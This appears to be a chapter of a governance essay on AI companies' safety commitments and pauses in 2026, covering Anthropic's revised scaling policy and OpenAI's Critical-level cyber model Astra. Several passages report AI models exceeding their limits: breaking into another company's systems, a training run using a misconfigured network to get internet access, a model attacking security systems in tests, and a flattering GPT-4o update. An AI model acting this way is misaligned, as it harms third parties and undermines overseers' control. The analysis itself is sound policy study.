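### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

Crossing the next thresholds, for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research, would have placed far heavier demands on Anthropic. People at the company generally understood the policy to require that it be able to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers by then. RAND, an American research institute, had described its highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so tightly that the effect would be similar.

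The people who would suffer from a pause also had to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. His account fits the earlier calculation about testing, in which a successor that gives up more by obeying has more to gain from not finding the danger.

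Under Anthropic's policy, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

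This was a sensible way to handle an ambiguous trigger, because the company could do most of what the threshold required without settling whether the model had crossed it. But it is practical only when the company loses little by taking the required action. Writing a report takes staff time, whereas a company that pauses as a precaution could lose its place in the market.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after that decision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, giving three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous cannot easily persuade others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels.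 Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Williams and Freund's comparison of the two texts shows how much changed.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No pause required |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Start with strict safeguards, and relax them if rivals do not match them | Start with weaker safeguards, and strengthen them if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
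| Protecting weights from states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI research thresholds | Automating an entry-level researcher, then dramatic acceleration | One threshold: two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in a single year |
| Public account of risk | Separate reports on particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report on the whole range of models every three to six months |

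Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promised a serious effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost was similar. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. It describes the goals as ambitious but does not treat them as hard commitments.

Version 3.0 reduces Anthropic's incentive to avoid finding that a model is dangerous, because such a finding no longer requires it to stop work on the model. This also weakens the finding's effect, since Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that the danger was unacceptably high and still justify releasing the model. The earlier cases of self-interested certifiers suggest that a drafter who wants both honest certification and severe consequences will usually have to make different people responsible for certifying the danger and for acting on the finding. Version 3.0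 instead leaves both jobs with Anthropic and makes the consequences milder.

Outside review is limited. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 required an independent reviewer only if a model was "highly capable", a bar Anthropic set very high, and the company had cut a significant amount from the public report. Version 3.2, of April 2026, also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of Anthropic's directors, request a review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 had already stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. None of these three updates restored the duty to pause.

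Version 3.1 also clarified the threshold for AI research. Anthropic confirmed that "two years of progress in one" meant that models would improve twice as fast, not that researchers would be twice as productive, as some readers had thought possible. The company may be close to this threshold, since METR estimated in November that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. However, METR compared the pace with that of 2024 and 2025, while the threshold uses 2018 to 2024. Under version 2.2, a finding that Anthropic had passed the equivalent threshold could have led to a pause, but under version 3.0 the company only has to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap.

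### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defends nearly all of it. He says such policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give legislators tested practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a core aim. He thinks goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner goes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. In his view, the old policy's demands were unachievable at the higher levels, and its focus on a few prominent measures may have drawn effort away from duller security work that would have protected against more threats.

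He also argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good. Companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity, and outsiders would probably see a false alarm because the evidence of danger was still unclear. He preferred to change the policy early and openly. He thought that waiting until the pause was due and then using the escape clause would have taught other developers that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient.

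Critics say Anthropic broke a commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the company abandoned promises, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The LessWrong copy of that post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He claims he called it empty from the start, and a reader there asked for evidence of this. Other critics say that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people had chosen careers because of it.

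Karnofsky concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself, and that the company was responsible for this impression. His 2024 primer had described if-then commitments as promises to delay a model when necessary, though it also recommended escape clauses. The policy's text had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, so the company was never bound in Elster's sense and probably did not break its own rules. But it had let people rely on a stronger promise than it had made, and those people have good reason to trust its next promise less.

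Williams and Freund work at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, but give only their own views. They were rather negative about version 3.0 at first and became more positive. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that it would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. If the real obstacle is a lack of collective action, they argue, the company should campaign harder for regulation. They suggest promises it could keep whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for safety work or a board vote before it deploys very capable models.

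### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI kept its rule about halting development, and in 2026 one of its models met the condition. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

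OpenAI could therefore end the halt without outside approval by writing the standard missing from the April 2025 version of its framework. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, so, like Anthropic, it did not specify the details for the most dangerous models.

Astra reached that level first. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

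Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also said it needed an approach extending beyond the framework, which it had begun to rewrite as its models approached the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

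The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified the model as Critical. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and take control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI could make this finding more easily than Anthropic could make its finding about biology, because testers can safely let a model attack their own computers.

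In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. In tests modelled on the July incident and run without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model on 3 September, two days after classifying it as Critical.

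The written rule influenced what OpenAI did but did not determine it. The rule gave OpenAI a definition to test against, which probably explains why the company acted in August, before it was sure. But the rule called for a full halt, and OpenAI chose a partial one. It could argue that the full halt did not yet apply, since it had not found that Astra was Critical. By the time it made that finding, it had introduced new safeguards and restarted its largest run, so the finding did not lead to a halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That is a judgement, and nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had made it correctly.

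An outside party might be able to enforce the framework through California's Senate Bill 53. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and possibly this law, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denies the allegation.

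### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work again in September, after a model in training used a misconfigured part of the network on the 20th to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. Under a written rule the company had adopted in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. This time the monitoring system raised an alert and a reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically, staff were confused about whether it should have, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

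OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI has since introduced a central control system that can stop any research job within 35 seconds and that blocks frontier research models if the system fails.

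The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the models the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic has also paused some of its work, although its policy no longer requires this. According to Axios, it said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. That month it also disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training environments. It later delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November 2026 to January 2027. The post by StanislavKrym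 that quotes Amodei's November essay calls this delay a six-week pause.

| Pause | Had the company written a trigger beforehand? | Who decided? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning, announced in August | Not for a halt of this kind, which followed a security incident and early test results | OpenAI | OpenAI had strengthened its research systems and monitoring |
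| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run and on some Astra work, August | In part: the framework required a halt at the Critical level | OpenAI | New security requirements. The large run restarted on 28 August, before the Critical finding |
| OpenAI's 11-day halt, September | For the run that escaped, probably. For the other models, no | OpenAI | Tighter isolation from the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, held back from September | In part: the framework bars release without adequate safeguards | OpenAI | Still held back in mid-November |
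| Anthropic's halted evaluations and training environments, summer | No: version 3.0 required no pause and did not cover cyberattacks | Anthropic | Anthropic's own judgement |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November to January | No | Anthropic | A planned end date |

In every case the company that paused also decided when to resume. Capability thresholds played only a small part in these pauses, and the most abrupt ones came after a model had already misbehaved. Incidents reveal a problem only after it has occurred, but they are much harder to dispute than test scores, especially when the victim is another company that can describe the attack in public. They also increase the developer's share of the harm, because an attack by its models exposes it to lawsuits and regulation. The developer may therefore decide to stop even if no written rule requires it.

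OpenAI's two halts were also short, lasting about 25 days in all, and it would probably have imposed the second even without a framework. Karnofsky's prediction in February that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's therefore still stands. But the halts count against the stronger claim that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop alone, because OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in three months without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

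### Withdrawing a model that people already use

A pause in training mainly affects the developer, but withdrawing a released model also affects its customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI had withdrawn the model to simplify its products, not because it was dangerous, so the decision was easy to reverse. But the protest succeeded even though the replacement was better at most tasks. A safety trigger might require the developer to withdraw its best model and offer customers something worse.

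Withdrawal is easier when the developer has an acceptable earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and began restoring the previous version three days later. Longer withdrawals are also possible, as when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days in 2026.

All this depends on the model running on computers the developer controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later instruction can recall the copies. Theft of the weights creates the same problem, which is why Anthropic's policy put so much emphasis on security. The trigger must therefore fire before the weights are published, although that is when the developer knows least about what the model can do. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it lists the release of weights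 among the changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date.

The earlier rule for doubtful alarms shows how much stricter the threshold should be for publishing a model's weights than for hosting it. When a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should hold a model back if the probability of danger is above 5 per cent. If the developer could prevent half the harm by withdrawing a hosted model after the first signs of trouble, a missed danger would be only 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold would rise to about 9.5 per cent. At a 7 per cent probability of danger, the developer could reasonably offer the model through its own servers but should not publish the weights.

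### Triggers that someone might have written in 2020

Some people who favour a pause propose retroactive if-then commitments, under which developers would now honour the triggers a sensible person would have written several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might well have told developers to stop if a model could break into well-protected systems without help, or if AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. Both had happened by September 2026. On this view, developers should already have stopped, and should resume only once safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and developers have put them in place.

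The argument has some force because a drafter in 2020 had no current product to protect. People who set a threshold just before a model reaches it know exactly what they would lose by stopping, and may move the threshold for that reason. But nobody signed these commitments, and it is easy in hindsight to imagine triggers that fit what happened. Real triggers from that period might also have been too cautious. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that is very weak by today's standards, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published the weights that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

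OpenAI had a good reason to change its mind about GPT-2, because it had learned something about the danger. A developer that moves a threshold only because stopping would now mean giving up more does what the threshold was meant to prevent. Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 are mostly of the second kind. When governments are slow and safeguards are unachievable, a company that pauses alone may give up more or accomplish less, but its models are no safer. The ambiguity of the tests is new information, but it shows only that Anthropic cannot tell how dangerous its models are. The company's 2023 promise to pause unless it could keep the risk acceptably low would have covered this uncertainty.
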